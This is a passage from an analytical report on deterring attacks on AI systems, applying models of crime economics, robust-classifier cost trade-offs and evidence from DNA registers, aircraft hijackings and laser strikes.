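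People with experience of the courts commonly believe that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a heavier punishment. In Becker's model this holds only if offenders like risk. For example, an offender might find the first year in prison as bad as losing $10,000 but the second only as bad as losing another $6,000. A 5% chance of one year is then an expected loss of $500. Doubling the chance raises that to $1,000, while doubling the sentence raises it only to $800. If each extra year were worse than the last, doubling the sentence would deter more than doubling the chance.

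The explanation uses the pattern it is supposed to explain as evidence that offenders like risk. Ignorance would produce the same pattern, because an offender who doesn't know the sentence can't react when it doubles.

### Penalties the attacker cannot pay

A penalty of $833,000 does little to deter someone who owns $20,000. Lawyers call people who can't pay the full amount a court orders "judgment proof", and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is about them. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, pairs this problem with that of the "disappearing defendant", who never comes before a court.

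Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts both into one expression. Someone who has caused harm h, owns assets y and faces a chance q of a lawsuit expects to pay

q × min(h, y)

where min picks the smaller of the two amounts. With harm of $1 million, assets of $20,000 and a 2% chance of a lawsuit, the expected payment is $400, or 0.04% of the harm.

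Shavell's model covers accidents, in which people choose how much care to take, rather than deliberate attacks. Both problems carry over to attacks, but a criminal court can address the first by imprisoning an attacker who has no money. It can't address the second this way, because it can't imprison someone nobody can find. Prison also costs everyone else money, whereas a fine, as Becker points out, costs society almost nothing because one side receives what the other pays.

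The accident model is a better fit for companies that deploy AI. Suppose a second sensor costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of a $1 million crash by one percentage point. It prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so the company should buy it. But a start-up with $300,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the sensor would save it only $3,000 and it has no financial reason to buy one. A large carmaker does have a financial reason if victims sue, and crash victims usually know whose car hit them. When someone learns to fool a spam filter, the people who get a little more spam each lose too little to sue.

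Where liability is very weak, Shavell finds that a safety standard set in advance works better. But the regulator doesn't know each company's risks, so a uniform robustness requirement would be too strict for a photo-sorting app and too lax for a robotaxi operator. When liability is weak but not negligible, the best policy in his model uses both. The standard is lower than it would be under regulation alone, and liability leads the riskier companies to exceed it. Shavell (1984) also notes in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that administrative costs affect the choice.

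For attacks on AI, this suggests that some of the law should target the defender. Authorities can find a carmaker and make it pay, even if the person who fooled its car is untraceable and has no money.

### Punishing the wrong person

So far the only mistake that courts and companies make is to miss the culprit. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study deterrence when the defender may blame the wrong party. Such mistakes weaken deterrence even if they make punishment more frequent, because a threat works only through the difference between attacking and not attacking. If an innocent person faces a chance e of punishment for somebody else's attack, his own attack pays when

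sB > k + (d − e)F

If the man with the sticker has a 5% chance of being punished when he attacks and a 2% chance when he doesn't, the expected punishment that deters him falls from $500 to $300, because he risks the other $200 either way. Online, e, the chance of being punished without attacking, can be considerable, because attackers can work through hijacked accounts whose owners then take the blame.

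Suspicion of one group also depends on how often others attack. In an example with two rival groups, A and B, evidence points to the guilty one 80% of the time. If both attack equally often, evidence against B is right 80% of the time, and a government that wants to be 75% sure will act on it. If A attacks four times as often as B, A commits 80 of every 100 attacks. The evidence then points to B in 16 of A's attacks and 16 of B's own, so evidence against B is right only half the time. The government stops acting on that evidence, and B can attack without consequences even though the forensic methods are as good as before.

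An operator that detects more attacks but gets no better at identifying attackers may gain nothing. If it guesses at the culprit in the extra cases, it can raise d and e by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

### When a robust model pays for itself

A defender can also make attacks unprofitable by lowering s. A robust model lowers s but makes more errors on ordinary inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* compares the cost of errors with and without a robust model.

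Let p be the attack rate, A the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and r the cost of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. If an ordinary error costs 1, the two models cost the same when

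(1 − p)(1 − A) + rp = (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + rp(1 − A + z)

The ordinary model is on the left and the robust one on the right. Cancelling what the two sides share leaves rp(A − z) = (1 − p)z. The robust model's savings on attacks, on the left, then equal its extra errors on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

The simplified equation printed in the paper omits a z, so this solution starts from the full equation. The table shows the result for a model with 95% accuracy.

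| Attack rate, p | Relative cost of an attack error, r | Largest loss worth accepting | The same, if attacks halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points | 0.475 points |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 0.94 points | 0.47 points |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.00095 points | 0.000475 points |
| 1% | 100 | 47.7 points | 31.8 points |

Attacks on one in a hundred thousand inputs can justify giving up nearly as much accuracy as attacks on one in a hundred, if each of the rarer attacks does a thousand times the damage. The last column shows how far policing can replace technical defences. In the first two rows, a robust model that gives up 0.7 points of accuracy is worth having unless arrests halve the number of attacks. In the bottom row, it is worth having either way.

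Training adds to the bill. The paper estimates that an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000 to train, and that a robust one can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Suppose the extra cost comes to D per prediction and every error costs the same amount, c. Then the robust model pays only if

c > D / (pA − z)

A defence that costs an extra $1 million over 100 million predictions adds one cent to each. With an attack rate of 1% and an accuracy loss of 0.5 percentage points, the defence pays only if each error costs more than $2.22. If the accuracy loss reaches 0.95 points, the defence doesn't pay, however much each error costs.

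Both assumptions about success make the formula too favourable to the robust model. Attacks on the ordinary model often fail, and the paper cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the acceptable loss in the first row shrinks from 0.95 to 0.28 points. At the car park's 6.67% success rate, it is 0.017 points, because a model that already gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong makes only slightly more errors under attack. Robust models also do worse under attack than the formula assumes. If the defended model gets only 75.28% of attacked inputs right, as the RobustBench leader for CIFAR-10 does under the ℓ∞ limit, the acceptable loss is 0.76 points.

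The weak point is p, which the paper assigns by judgement rather than measurement, using values such as "low", "medium" and roughly zero. It sets p near zero for white-box attacks on the grounds that anyone with that much access has easier options. For instance, someone who could tamper with a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more simply alter the patient's record.

Companies can measure p to some extent by having people check a random sample of predictions, as the paper recommends. If 300 checks turn up no attack, p is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that p is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean checks. Audits can therefore measure p well enough for frequent attacks that do little damage, but hardly for rare and disastrous ones, where knowing p matters most.

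The paper prefers to lower p by other means, such as letting only customers with a credit card query the model. In the attacker's inequality, a credit card check raises both k and d. One of the paper's cases is a fraud in China in which attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and took $77 million. The paper suggests making people register in person and then sign with a cryptographic key. That would have forced the attackers to appear in person, much like the man at the junction.

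### Attackers who adapt

The break-even formula treats p as fixed, but attackers decide whether to attack partly based on the defence. Game theory models choices that depend on each other. Its usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, let a defender choose between an ordinary and a robust model while an attacker chooses whether to attack. If all errors cost the same, the robust model pays only when the attack rate exceeds

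accuracy lost on ordinary inputs / (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs + accuracy gained on attacked inputs)

Under the more restrictive assumptions of the previous calculation, this also gives p = z/A. One well-known defence of an image classifier lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and its break-even point was about 17%. For a second family of defences it was about 10%, but the version its inventors recommended was worthwhile only above about 30%.

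Those are very high attack rates, but they hold only if an error on an attacked input costs no more than any other error. If it costs 100 times as much, the 17% falls to 0.2%. The attack rate on a spam filter may be below 17%, and the rate on a payment system could well be above 0.2%.

On the other side of the game, the attacker attacks if the success rate exceeds

(k + P) / (B + P)

where P is the penalty for a failed attack and k is now the cost of each attempt. Samsinger and colleagues take P to be negligible, on the ground that most such crimes go unpunished for lack of laws, enforcement and forensic tools. If the gain is large compared with k, a rational attacker then attacks at every opportunity. The defender may still be right to leave the model undefended, because the attacker may be able to reach only 1% of the inputs. A low attack rate, in other words, doesn't require that anyone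 is afraid of the police.

Penalising attackers only when they fail suits fraud, where a successful attempt looks like an ordinary payment. The stop-sign attack is nearly the opposite case. If it fails, the car stops as usual and nobody examines the sign, but if it succeeds, there may be a crash and an investigation.

The equations also show what happens when P isn't negligible. In an invented example, the ordinary model has 95% accuracy and withstands 10% of attacks, while the robust one has 90% accuracy and withstands 60%. The break-even attack rate is 5/(5 + 50), or 9.1%. Attackers can reach 20% of the inputs, and each attempt costs them almost nothing.

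| Penalty for a failed attack | Success rate an attacker needs | Attack rate | Defender's use of the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | always |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 9.1% | 80% of the time |
| Four times the gain | 80% | 9.1% | 20% of the time |
| Ten times the gain | 91% | 0% | never |

The penalty quadruples between the second and third rows, but the attack rate stays the same. Because the penalty is higher, the defender uses the robust model less. This improves accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it also lets more attacks succeed, which makes attacking worthwhile again. Attacks stop only when the penalty is so high that even the undefended model isn't worth attacking.

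Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such a balance would last in practice, since a small change by either side upsets it. The example still shows a risk in using a lower p in the break-even formula after a crackdown, because p may rise part of the way back once defenders relax.

In some attacks the attacker keeps the gain even if caught. A malicious app has already earned advertising money by the time the store removes it, and what its owner loses is future income. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* models this situation, with a defender who must also avoid flagging honest users. If the defender always flagged behaviour above the same threshold, attackers would stay just under it. In most cases the defender therefore does best to vary the threshold at random, so that more profitable attacks face a higher chance of detection. For two attacks that earn R₁ and R₂, the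 chances have to differ by

(R₂ − R₁) / C

where C is what detection costs the attacker. If C is $1,000, an attack that earns $100 more needs a chance of detection 10 percentage points higher. If C is $2,000, 5 points are enough. A heavier loss for the attackers lets the defender treat their different attacks more alike.

The attackers should imitate honest users, mostly using each of the more profitable patterns of behaviour in proportion to how often honest users show it. If they used one pattern more often than that, the defender would gain by always flagging it.

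None of this works against disposable accounts. If losing an account costs the attacker $50, the chance of detection would have to rise by 200 percentage points to offset an extra $100 of profit, which is impossible. The attacker should choose the most profitable attack and accept certain detection. The model also doesn't fit an email filter that blocks spam before anyone reads it, since a blocked message earns nothing.

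### Cheaper attacks and the arms race

AI tools mostly change the attacker's preparation cost. If they cut it from $200 to $20 for both attackers in the earlier examples, the success rate the man with the sticker needs falls only from 47% to 35%, because he still faces $500 of expected punishment. The woman at her keyboard faces only $6 of expected punishment, so preparation was nearly all of her cost, and the rate she needs falls from 14% to less than 2%.

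Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which attacker and defender both invest in AI. Slightly simplified, the chance of a breach is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)(1 + g))

where b is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack and g is the strength that AI adds to the defence. Start with b at 20%. A defender who raises g to 3 cuts the chance to 5.9%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack, the chance rises to 11.1%. But the attacker will also direct AI at the particular defences in place, and if that halves g, the chance is 16.7%. Bono calls the share of effectiveness that the defence loses in this way the adversarial discount. The more a defender has built, the more there is to wear down, so investment in defence can give the attacker a reason to invest too.

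A company with many systems to protect has a further problem if the same analysts have to watch all of them. Bono measures the balance between attack and defence as the effect of one more unit of attacking AI on the chance of a breach, divided by the effect of one more unit of defending AI. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. If the ratio is 0.5 for a single system, it is 5 for ten systems that share no warning signs. It falls to 0.91 if each system gets half the benefit of what the others detect, and to 0.5 with full sharing, however many systems there are.

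Sharing also affects the choice of method. A campaign across several systems leaves traces in each, and a defender who connects them can spot it, so Bono concludes that above a certain level of sharing attackers switch to simple attacks on one system. This follows almost directly from his assumptions, one of which is that the advantage of a complex attack turns negative as sharing increases. The conclusion is still plausible, though it is the opposite of the result in the junction example, where the threat of punishment favoured the subtle method. In both cases the attacker chooses the method that leaves less for the defender to notice. An attacker with a great deal to gain, such as a state after valuable infrastructure, will change its method rather than give up the target.

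Attackers in Bono's model do not risk arrest. Detection only makes their attacks less likely to succeed, so what he calls deterrence is target hardening. He also argues, without deriving it formally, that companies spend too much on defences that merely divert attackers to other companies, and too little on sharing what they detect, because most of the benefit of sharing goes to others. The model omits another benefit of sharing, which is that investigators have a better chance of identifying an attacker who has hit several companies if they can read all the companies' logs together.

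## Crime studies on whether the risk of being caught prevents attacks

Pooling logs to identify attackers prevents attacks only if attackers respond to the risk of capture. The economic models assume they do, and criminologists and economists have tested this assumption on ordinary crime since the 1960s. Nobody in their studies attacked an AI system, so the value of each finding depends on how closely the offenders resemble people who do.

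### Certainty and severity

Nagin concludes from his review of the research that the chance of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence deters hardly anyone. These findings are hard to reconcile with Becker's model, in which a heavier penalty can make up for a smaller chance of punishment.

The first studies compared American states and couldn't establish whether punishment deters crime. A state may change its punishments because crime has risen, so a link between the two doesn't show which caused which. The studies also couldn't separate deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crime by keeping offenders locked up. Nagin relies more on five later studies of what happens when the threat of prison changes.

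| Threat of prison | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jail for not paying a court-ordered fine | Randomised trial of ways to collect fines | Large |
| 25 years or more for a third serious conviction (California) | People with two serious convictions, against people with one who had stood trial for a second | About 20% fewer arrests |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes (Richmond, Virginia) | Juveniles in Richmond, and other cities | None apparent |
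| Adult courts from age 18 (Florida) | Offences just before and just after the birthday | Very small, and statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Adult courts from the age of majority (national survey of young men) | Before and after that age | None convincing |

A short spell in jail seems to deter people when it is almost certain to follow, as it was for those who didn't pay their fines. Adding years to a long sentence deters them much less. The Californian law prevented some crimes, but researchers calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than those crimes would have.

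The young men in the last study also estimated how likely they were to go to jail for stealing a car. Their average estimate rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority, but their reported behaviour didn't change. So offenders can notice a higher risk of jail and still offend as much as before.

In the earlier example, the penalty was set at about $833,000 to make up for the low chance of catching the woman at her keyboard. These studies suggest that it would deter her far less than the multiplication implies.

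### Officers on the street and detectives afterwards

The evidence that a higher risk of being caught deters crime comes mainly from changes in police presence. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. In Washington after 2001, terrorism alerts brought extra police to the area around the National Mall, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine evaluations of such patrols found significant reductions in crime, and none found much crime moving to nearby areas.

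Nagin distinguishes between police as "sentinels", whose presence discourages crime, and as "apprehension agents", who catch people after a crime, which may deter others. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing. Strong evidence that the apprehension role deters crime is limited, and he thinks better investigations probably don't raise the risk of arrest by much. Studies found that rapid responses to emergency calls didn't increase arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has fled.

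This weakens the case for deterring online attacks by tracing them. The man at the junction has to get past sentinels, including police, passers-by and drivers, while the woman at her keyboard has only detectives to fear. The Danish experience of 1944 fits this pattern, since fraudsters don't have to get past police on the street either. Patrols wouldn't protect road signs very well, though, because they work when crime is concentrated in a few places. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police, but someone who wants to fool a passing car can choose almost any sign in the city.

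The research also bears on which link in the chain from attack to punishment to strengthen. In the earlier example, making punishment certain after identification raised the woman's risk tenfold, and so did improving identification. Only the second change has research behind it. NIJ reports good evidence that a higher chance of apprehension increases deterrence, but no evidence that a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment does. That partly reflects what researchers have studied. Nagin says the policing research does not address laws that require prison after an arrest, so it has not shown that they fail. Getting caught must also lead to some unpleasant consequence, or people would have no reason to fear it.

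Would-be offenders respond to the risk they perceive. In surveys, people who think they would get caught report committing, or intending to commit, fewer crimes. This deterrent effect is hard to measure from police records, because arrests per reported crime leave out every opportunity that somebody passed up as too risky. A junction with an officer on the corner, for example, may have no arrests because the officer's presence deters people from offending there.

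### The Danish DNA register

*The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, is the closest test of attribution itself. It tracks what some offenders in Denmark did after a reform made them much easier to identify without changing how many police officers they saw.

Danish police have run a DNA database since July 2000. It holds profiles of known suspects and samples from crime scenes, and a match between them can give police the name of someone they had no other reason to suspect. At first, police could add suspects only in a few very serious crimes, such as murder and rape, and only if the DNA was essential to the case. From May 2005, they could add anyone charged with an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, including burglary and simple assault. The share of charged men added to the database rose from 4% in May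 to almost 40% in October.

Anker and colleagues compared men aged 18 to 30 who were charged in the two years before the reform with those charged in the two years after it. They left out June to September 2005, when summer holidays had delayed the new procedure. The sample contained 66,911 charges against 38,674 men. Whether a man was charged in spring or autumn 2005 had little to do with his character, so any sudden change in reoffending was probably due to the register. But the reform added only about 35 of every 100 charged men to the register. To estimate the effect on those men, the researchers in essence divided the difference in reoffending between the two groups by 0.35, which turns a difference of about 2.3 percentage points into an effect of 6.5 points.

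| Time since the charge | Share convicted of a new crime before the reform | Reduction from registration | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15.3% | 6.5 points | 42% |
| 2 years | 29.8% | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 3 years | 37.5% | 4.7 points | 13% |

The three-year figure falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the weakening comes from the comparison itself, because men who had escaped registration the first time could enter the register when police charged them again. The fear of being caught may also wear off, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

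Two checks support the one-year result. The effect disappeared when Anker and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years. They also found a fall in crime when they compared crimes that usually led to registration with crimes that did so less often. Nationally, reported crime dropped by around 5% and reported burglaries by 5% to 10%. The researchers found no effect on sexual offences, which were rare in the sample, and no statistically significant deterrence among older offenders.

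### How much deterrence for each extra detection

Convictions are an awkward measure of deterrence, because a man on the DNA register is easier to convict. If he commits fewer crimes but police solve a larger share of them, the number of convictions may hardly change. Anker and colleagues used laboratory delays to separate the two effects. DNA from a crime scene usually takes up to four weeks to process, so when police charged someone within three weeks of the crime, they can't have found him through the register. Convictions after such quick charges fell by 43% in the first year, which must be due to deterrence. By comparing quick charges with slow ones, they then worked out how many extra crimes the register helped to solve.

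The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in the chance of detection:

elasticity = percentage change in crime / percentage change in the chance of detection

Over three years, the average man would have committed an estimated 1.633 crimes without registration. Registration prevented 0.523 of them, or 32%. It also led police to solve an extra 0.077 crimes per man, or 4.7% of the 1.633. Police had been solving 39.9% of crimes, so the extra 4.7 percentage points raised the chance of detection by 11.8%. Dividing the 32% drop in crime by 11.8% gives a 2.7% drop for each 1% increase in the chance of detection.

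That response is stronger than earlier studies found. In those, 1% more spending on inputs such as police officers cut crime by 0.1% to 2%, but Anker and colleagues point out that 1% more officers should raise detection by less than 1%. Their estimate converts convictions into crimes by assuming that deterrence is equally strong for crimes that police solve quickly and those they solve slowly. If the two differ by 20%, the elasticity becomes −2.4 or −2.9.

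The study fills part of the gap in Nagin's review by showing that the prospect of being identified later can deter people even when no officer is in sight. The men knew about the threat because they had given the sample themselves, and they may even have overestimated it. Anker and colleagues mention futuristic television crime shows as a possible reason. If the men believed that registration had raised their risk by 24% rather than 12%, they would have responded only half as strongly to each 1% increase in perceived risk. An AI company might infer that an identity check customers notice deters more than log analysis they have never heard of, at least until they learn how well the check works.

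### From Danish burglars to attackers of AI systems

Everyone in the Danish sample had already been charged with a crime, and they had three earlier charges on average, so they knew what arrest was like and were known to the police. Many would-be attackers of AI systems have no record, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them easier or harder to deter. Registration reduced reconvictions within a year by 71% among men facing their first charge and by 30% among the others, so people with less of a criminal past may respond more. But existing threats had failed to stop even the first-timers. Anker and colleagues warn that their results do not extend to the whole population.

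The men also had no easy way to avoid identification. People shed skin cells constantly, and removing every trace from a burgled house would take slow, careful cleaning with something like bleach. Many offenders don't even wear gloves. The woman at her keyboard can buy another prepaid phone, and the number, unlike her DNA, isn't permanently tied to her. If better tracing only leads attackers to hide better, the deterrent effect could be much smaller than in Denmark.

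The study covered only residents of Denmark, who were within reach of Danish police and courts. An attacker in another country may not care whether investigators identify her.

The elasticity comes from a rise of about 12% in a detection rate that was already near 40%. The woman's chance of being noticed and identified was only 0.6%, and raising her chance of identification from 2% to 20% is a tenfold increase. If an elasticity of −2.7 held over that whole range, attacks would fall by a factor of about 500, but the Danish reform is not enough evidence for that prediction. As far as Anker and colleagues knew, no one had estimated this elasticity before. The only earlier study of DNA databases and crime, by Doleac using American data, measured the combined effect of deterrence and detection.

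### How America stopped its hijackings

DNA registration does not make houses harder to burgle. Governments responding to aircraft hijacking, however, made planes harder to hijack and hijackers more likely to be caught at almost the same time, as a carmaker and the police might do together for attacks on cars.

Hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American aircraft from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973, and ten in the next three years. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, tried to explain the drop. Within a year of the crime, police had caught 15% of the 1968 hijackers, 60% of the 1972 hijackers, and all of those from 1973 on. Sentences also grew longer, averaging almost 30 years for those imposed from 1972 to 1974. Armed air marshals rode on selected flights from late 1970. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage electronically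 for weapons. The next month, the United States and Cuba, the hijackers' most common destination, agreed to return hijackers or punish them.

Landes used data up to 1972 to estimate how the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of the sentence affected the number of hijackings. He then projected how many hijackings the United States would have had from 1973 to 1976 if screening had not been compulsory and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. He estimated 41 to 60 more than the 11 that took place. His summary gives an upper figure of 67, but his detailed results and cost calculation use 60.

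The effect of capture remained when Landes allowed for foreign hijackings, a test of whether hijacking was a fad that would have died out anyway. He reasoned that a fad would have risen and fallen abroad at the same time, and hijacking did to some extent. But halving the foreign number in the peak years would have gone with 15% to 19% fewer American hijackings, while raising the chance of capture from the actual 45% to 80% would have meant 55% to 63% fewer. Changes in American capture rates and sentences also did not predict hijackings abroad, as they should have if they had only coincided with the end of a worldwide fad.

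### Why screening is hard to separate from capture

Screeners stop a passenger with a gun from boarding and hand him to the police. If a hijacker gets through and says he has a bomb, the crew can reasonably doubt it because he has walked through a detector. They are then more willing to resist him, so he is more likely to be captured. Screening therefore lowers s, the chance of success, and raises d, the chance of punishment, in the attacker's inequality, sB > k + dF.

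Landes attributed about 55% of the prevented hijackings to changes at the gate. He repeated his projection with the higher capture rates that the authorities achieved from 1973, which explained some of the prevented hijackings, and credited the rest to the gate. The gate's share therefore also includes the effect of anything else that changed in early 1973 and had no effect on capture in the air. The share also depends on the projection's starting point, an 81% chance of capture in 1972, which is well above the 60% of that year's hijackers whom police caught within twelve months. With a lower starting point, the rise in capture would explain more of the prevented hijackings and the gate would explain less.

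Even the 55% figure for the gate mixes deterrence with target hardening. A would-be hijacker who leaves his pistol at home may fear arrest at the checkpoint, or he may see that the plan can't work. Others may have tried and failed without being counted, since the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted a hijacking only if the person had got past the security gate. Defences of AI systems can likewise make an attack harder and increase the attacker's risk of being caught. Limiting the number of queries per account slows an attacker and forces her to open more accounts, each giving her another chance to make a mistake that identifies her.

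The cost of screening per hijacking prevented depends on how much of the drop in hijackings is attributed to screening. Landes estimated that screening cost an extra $194 million in 1974 dollars from 1973 to 1976, after subtracting savings on marshals and other security staff.

| Assumption | Hijackings that screening prevented | Cost of preventing each |
|---|---|---|
| Screening deserves all the credit | 41 to 60 | $3.24 million to $4.74 million |
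| The Cuban treaty deserves all the credit for increased capture | about 21 to 41 | $4.74 million to $9.25 million |

The second assumption overstates the treaty's effect. By 1972, only a quarter of hijackers were trying to reach Cuba, and screening also made capture more likely. The extra cost of screening was about 26 cents per passenger. Landes calculated that this was worth paying if a hijacking did between $76,718 and $219,221 of harm to each person on board, though he had no figure for the time passengers lost in queues. Most of the hijackings he studied were detours or demands for ransom. An attack like those of 11 September 2001 would change the calculation completely, just as a high relative cost of an attack error did in the formula for robust models.

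### Terrorists and other hard cases

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) studied whether the same measures worked on hijackers around the world who had different motives. They used data on 826 attempts up to 1985 to estimate how each policy changed the hazard of another attempt, roughly the chance of one on a given day.

They had to treat the measures of early 1973 as a single policy. Metal detectors, the Cuban agreement and a requirement for police at every checkpoint had all arrived within about a month. The coefficients in their model convert into these changes:

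| Type of hijacking | Change in hazard after early 1973 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| From US airports | −80% | yes |
| From airports elsewhere | −48% | yes |
| Not terrorist | −63% | yes |
| Terrorist | −47% | no |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced hijackings by ordinary criminals but had no impact on hijackings by terrorists. But the estimate for terrorists rests on only 123 cases and is compatible with anything from a fall of 77% to a rise of 17%, so it doesn't show that the measures had no impact. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the support for it weak.

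Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the measures were strictest and came first. The 47% fall in terrorist hijackings is almost identical to the 48% fall in all hijackings that began elsewhere, so the gap between terrorists and other hijackers may have more to do with where the hijackings began than with ideology. It is still plausible that the threat of prison means little to someone who expects to die, but these figures are poor evidence for it.

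Landes's figures on mentally ill hijackers are also a reason not to assume that a whole group can't be deterred. Courts sent 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before 1973 to mental institutions (25%), and 2 of the 12 caught afterwards (17%). If the near-certainty of capture had deterred only sane people, the share should have risen. But with only 12 people in the later group, one different verdict would have changed its share by eight percentage points.

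Two findings on the other policies suggest that offenders have to know about a measure before it can deter them. In January 1972, the FAA ordered airlines to screen passengers more tightly, using any of several methods such as checking behaviour or identity, but hijackings from American airports didn't fall. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the public noticed metal detectors more. When Cuba announced in October 1970 that hijacking was a crime, the hazard of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third. Dugan and colleagues class this as an increase in severity, but it could equally count as an increase in certainty, because hijackers lost a place where they had been safe from prosecution. The change established the third link in the chain from attack to punishment, which requires the conduct to be an offence where the attacker can be reached.

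### Copycats

In November 1971, a man calling himself D. B. Cooper hijacked an airliner, collected $200,000 and parachuted out. Nobody has ever found him. Landes counts seventeen imitators, who demanded more than $300,000 on average. Police captured fourteen, shooting one of them, and the other three were shot dead. The eleven who went to prison received sentences averaging 43 years. The parachute hijackings had stopped by the end of 1972, before compulsory screening began.

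Landes treats that as deterrence without screening. But engineers had also modified the rear doors of the two aircraft types the hijackers used so that they no longer opened in flight, and anyone who jumped from a front door was likely to hit the plane.

In a statistical study summarised by Dugan and colleagues, Holden measured imitation among American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. On average, each successful hijacking for ransom led to two further attempts, typically after 44 days, and each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 attempts, typically after 60 days. Failed attempts produced no imitators. Dugan and colleagues found much the same pattern over a longer period. The hazard of another hijacking rose after a run of successes, but not after a run of attempts when successes and failures were counted together.

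Holden's averages imply a threshold. If a share q of ransom hijackings succeeds, then each attempt leads on average to

2 × q

further attempts. Imitation can keep the wave going only if more than half of the attempts succeed. At one success in eighteen, each attempt leads to only 0.11 more, and the wave soon dies out. Hijackings for transport lead to 0.75 × q more, which is below one even if every attempt succeeds, so something besides imitation must have sustained them.

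Capturing attackers can therefore end a wave of attacks even if it makes no one more afraid of prison, because it removes the successes that others would copy. Engineering that makes attempts fail has the same effect. The break-even formula for robust models leaves out this benefit because it treats the attack rate as fixed. If attacks on cars spread as ransom hijackings did, preventing one well-publicised success would also prevent two later attempts. Nobody has shown that they spread this way, and attacks that newspapers don't report would not inspire imitators.

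### Lasers pointed at aircraft

Unlike a hijacker, who has to board the plane, someone who shines a laser into a cockpit can stand in a garden miles from the airport and be indoors again a minute later. The crime resembles a physical attack on a car's camera from a distance, except that the victims are human pilots.

Pilots report laser strikes to the FAA, and the number of reports has changed sharply in recent years. It reached a record in 2023, according to the FAA's *Dangerous Laser Strikes Increase to Highest Numbers* (2024). Later figures come from the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High* (2025) and *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026), and from AirPro News' *FAA Reports 24% Drop in Laser Strikes on Aircraft in 2026* (2026).

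| Period | Reported laser strikes | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 9,400 (calculated from the 2023 increase) | |
| 2023 | 13,304 | +41% |
| 2024 | 12,840 | −3% |
| 2025 | 10,994 | −14% |
| January to July 2026 | 4,470 | −24% |

Under federal law, a person who aims a laser at an aircraft faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 criminal fine, and the FAA can impose its own fine of up to $11,000 for each violation. Prosecutors do bring cases. AOPA's *Laser strikes persist* reports that a federal grand jury indicted a man from Washington state for this offense in March 2025. Pilots have reported 337 injuries from laser strikes since 2010, nine of them in 2025.

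Heavier penalties probably don't explain the recent fall in strikes, because the FAA's maximum fine for a single violation was the same in early 2024 as in early 2026. The FAA credits pilots' reports, which helped it direct outreach and police training to the places with the most strikes. If that is right, strikes may have fallen because of a greater risk of being caught rather than harsher punishment, as Nagin would expect.

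The counts can't confirm that the risk of being caught reduced attacks. They measure reports, so they also change when pilots become more or less willing to file one. The FAA's announcement for 2025 doesn't include the number of arrests, and without it nobody can tell whether the risk of capture rose. There was also no comparison group without the outreach. Reports may just be falling back after an unusually high 2023, since they were still about 17% higher in 2025 than in 2022.

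Individual cases show more clearly what makes capture likely. On the night of June 30, 2026, a laser hit a Nebraska State Patrol plane over the city of Lincoln. Little Apple Post's *2 jailed after laser strike on State Patrol aircraft* (2026) reports that the crew worked out which street corner it came from and directed police there by radio. The officers found two people, a laser and drugs. They arrested both for drug possession, and troopers cited one for attempted assault over the laser. The offender was easier to catch because she had targeted a plane whose crew could locate her, and because she stayed where she was.

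In the first half of 2026, pilots landing at the airport in Yakima, Washington, filed more than 19 reports of a bright green laser following them. By late June the FBI was investigating, according to KIRO 7's *FBI investigates laser attacks at Yakima airport* (2026). An airliner on its final approach can't circle back to find the source. A car with cameras on every side is better placed to record whoever interferes with it, provided someone keeps and reviews the footage.

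## The record of attacks on robotaxis and what happened to the attackers

Robotaxis are a good test of whether filming attackers leads to punishment, because people attack the cars in public and the cars film in every direction. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has 29 cameras on each of its newest Jaguars, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026).

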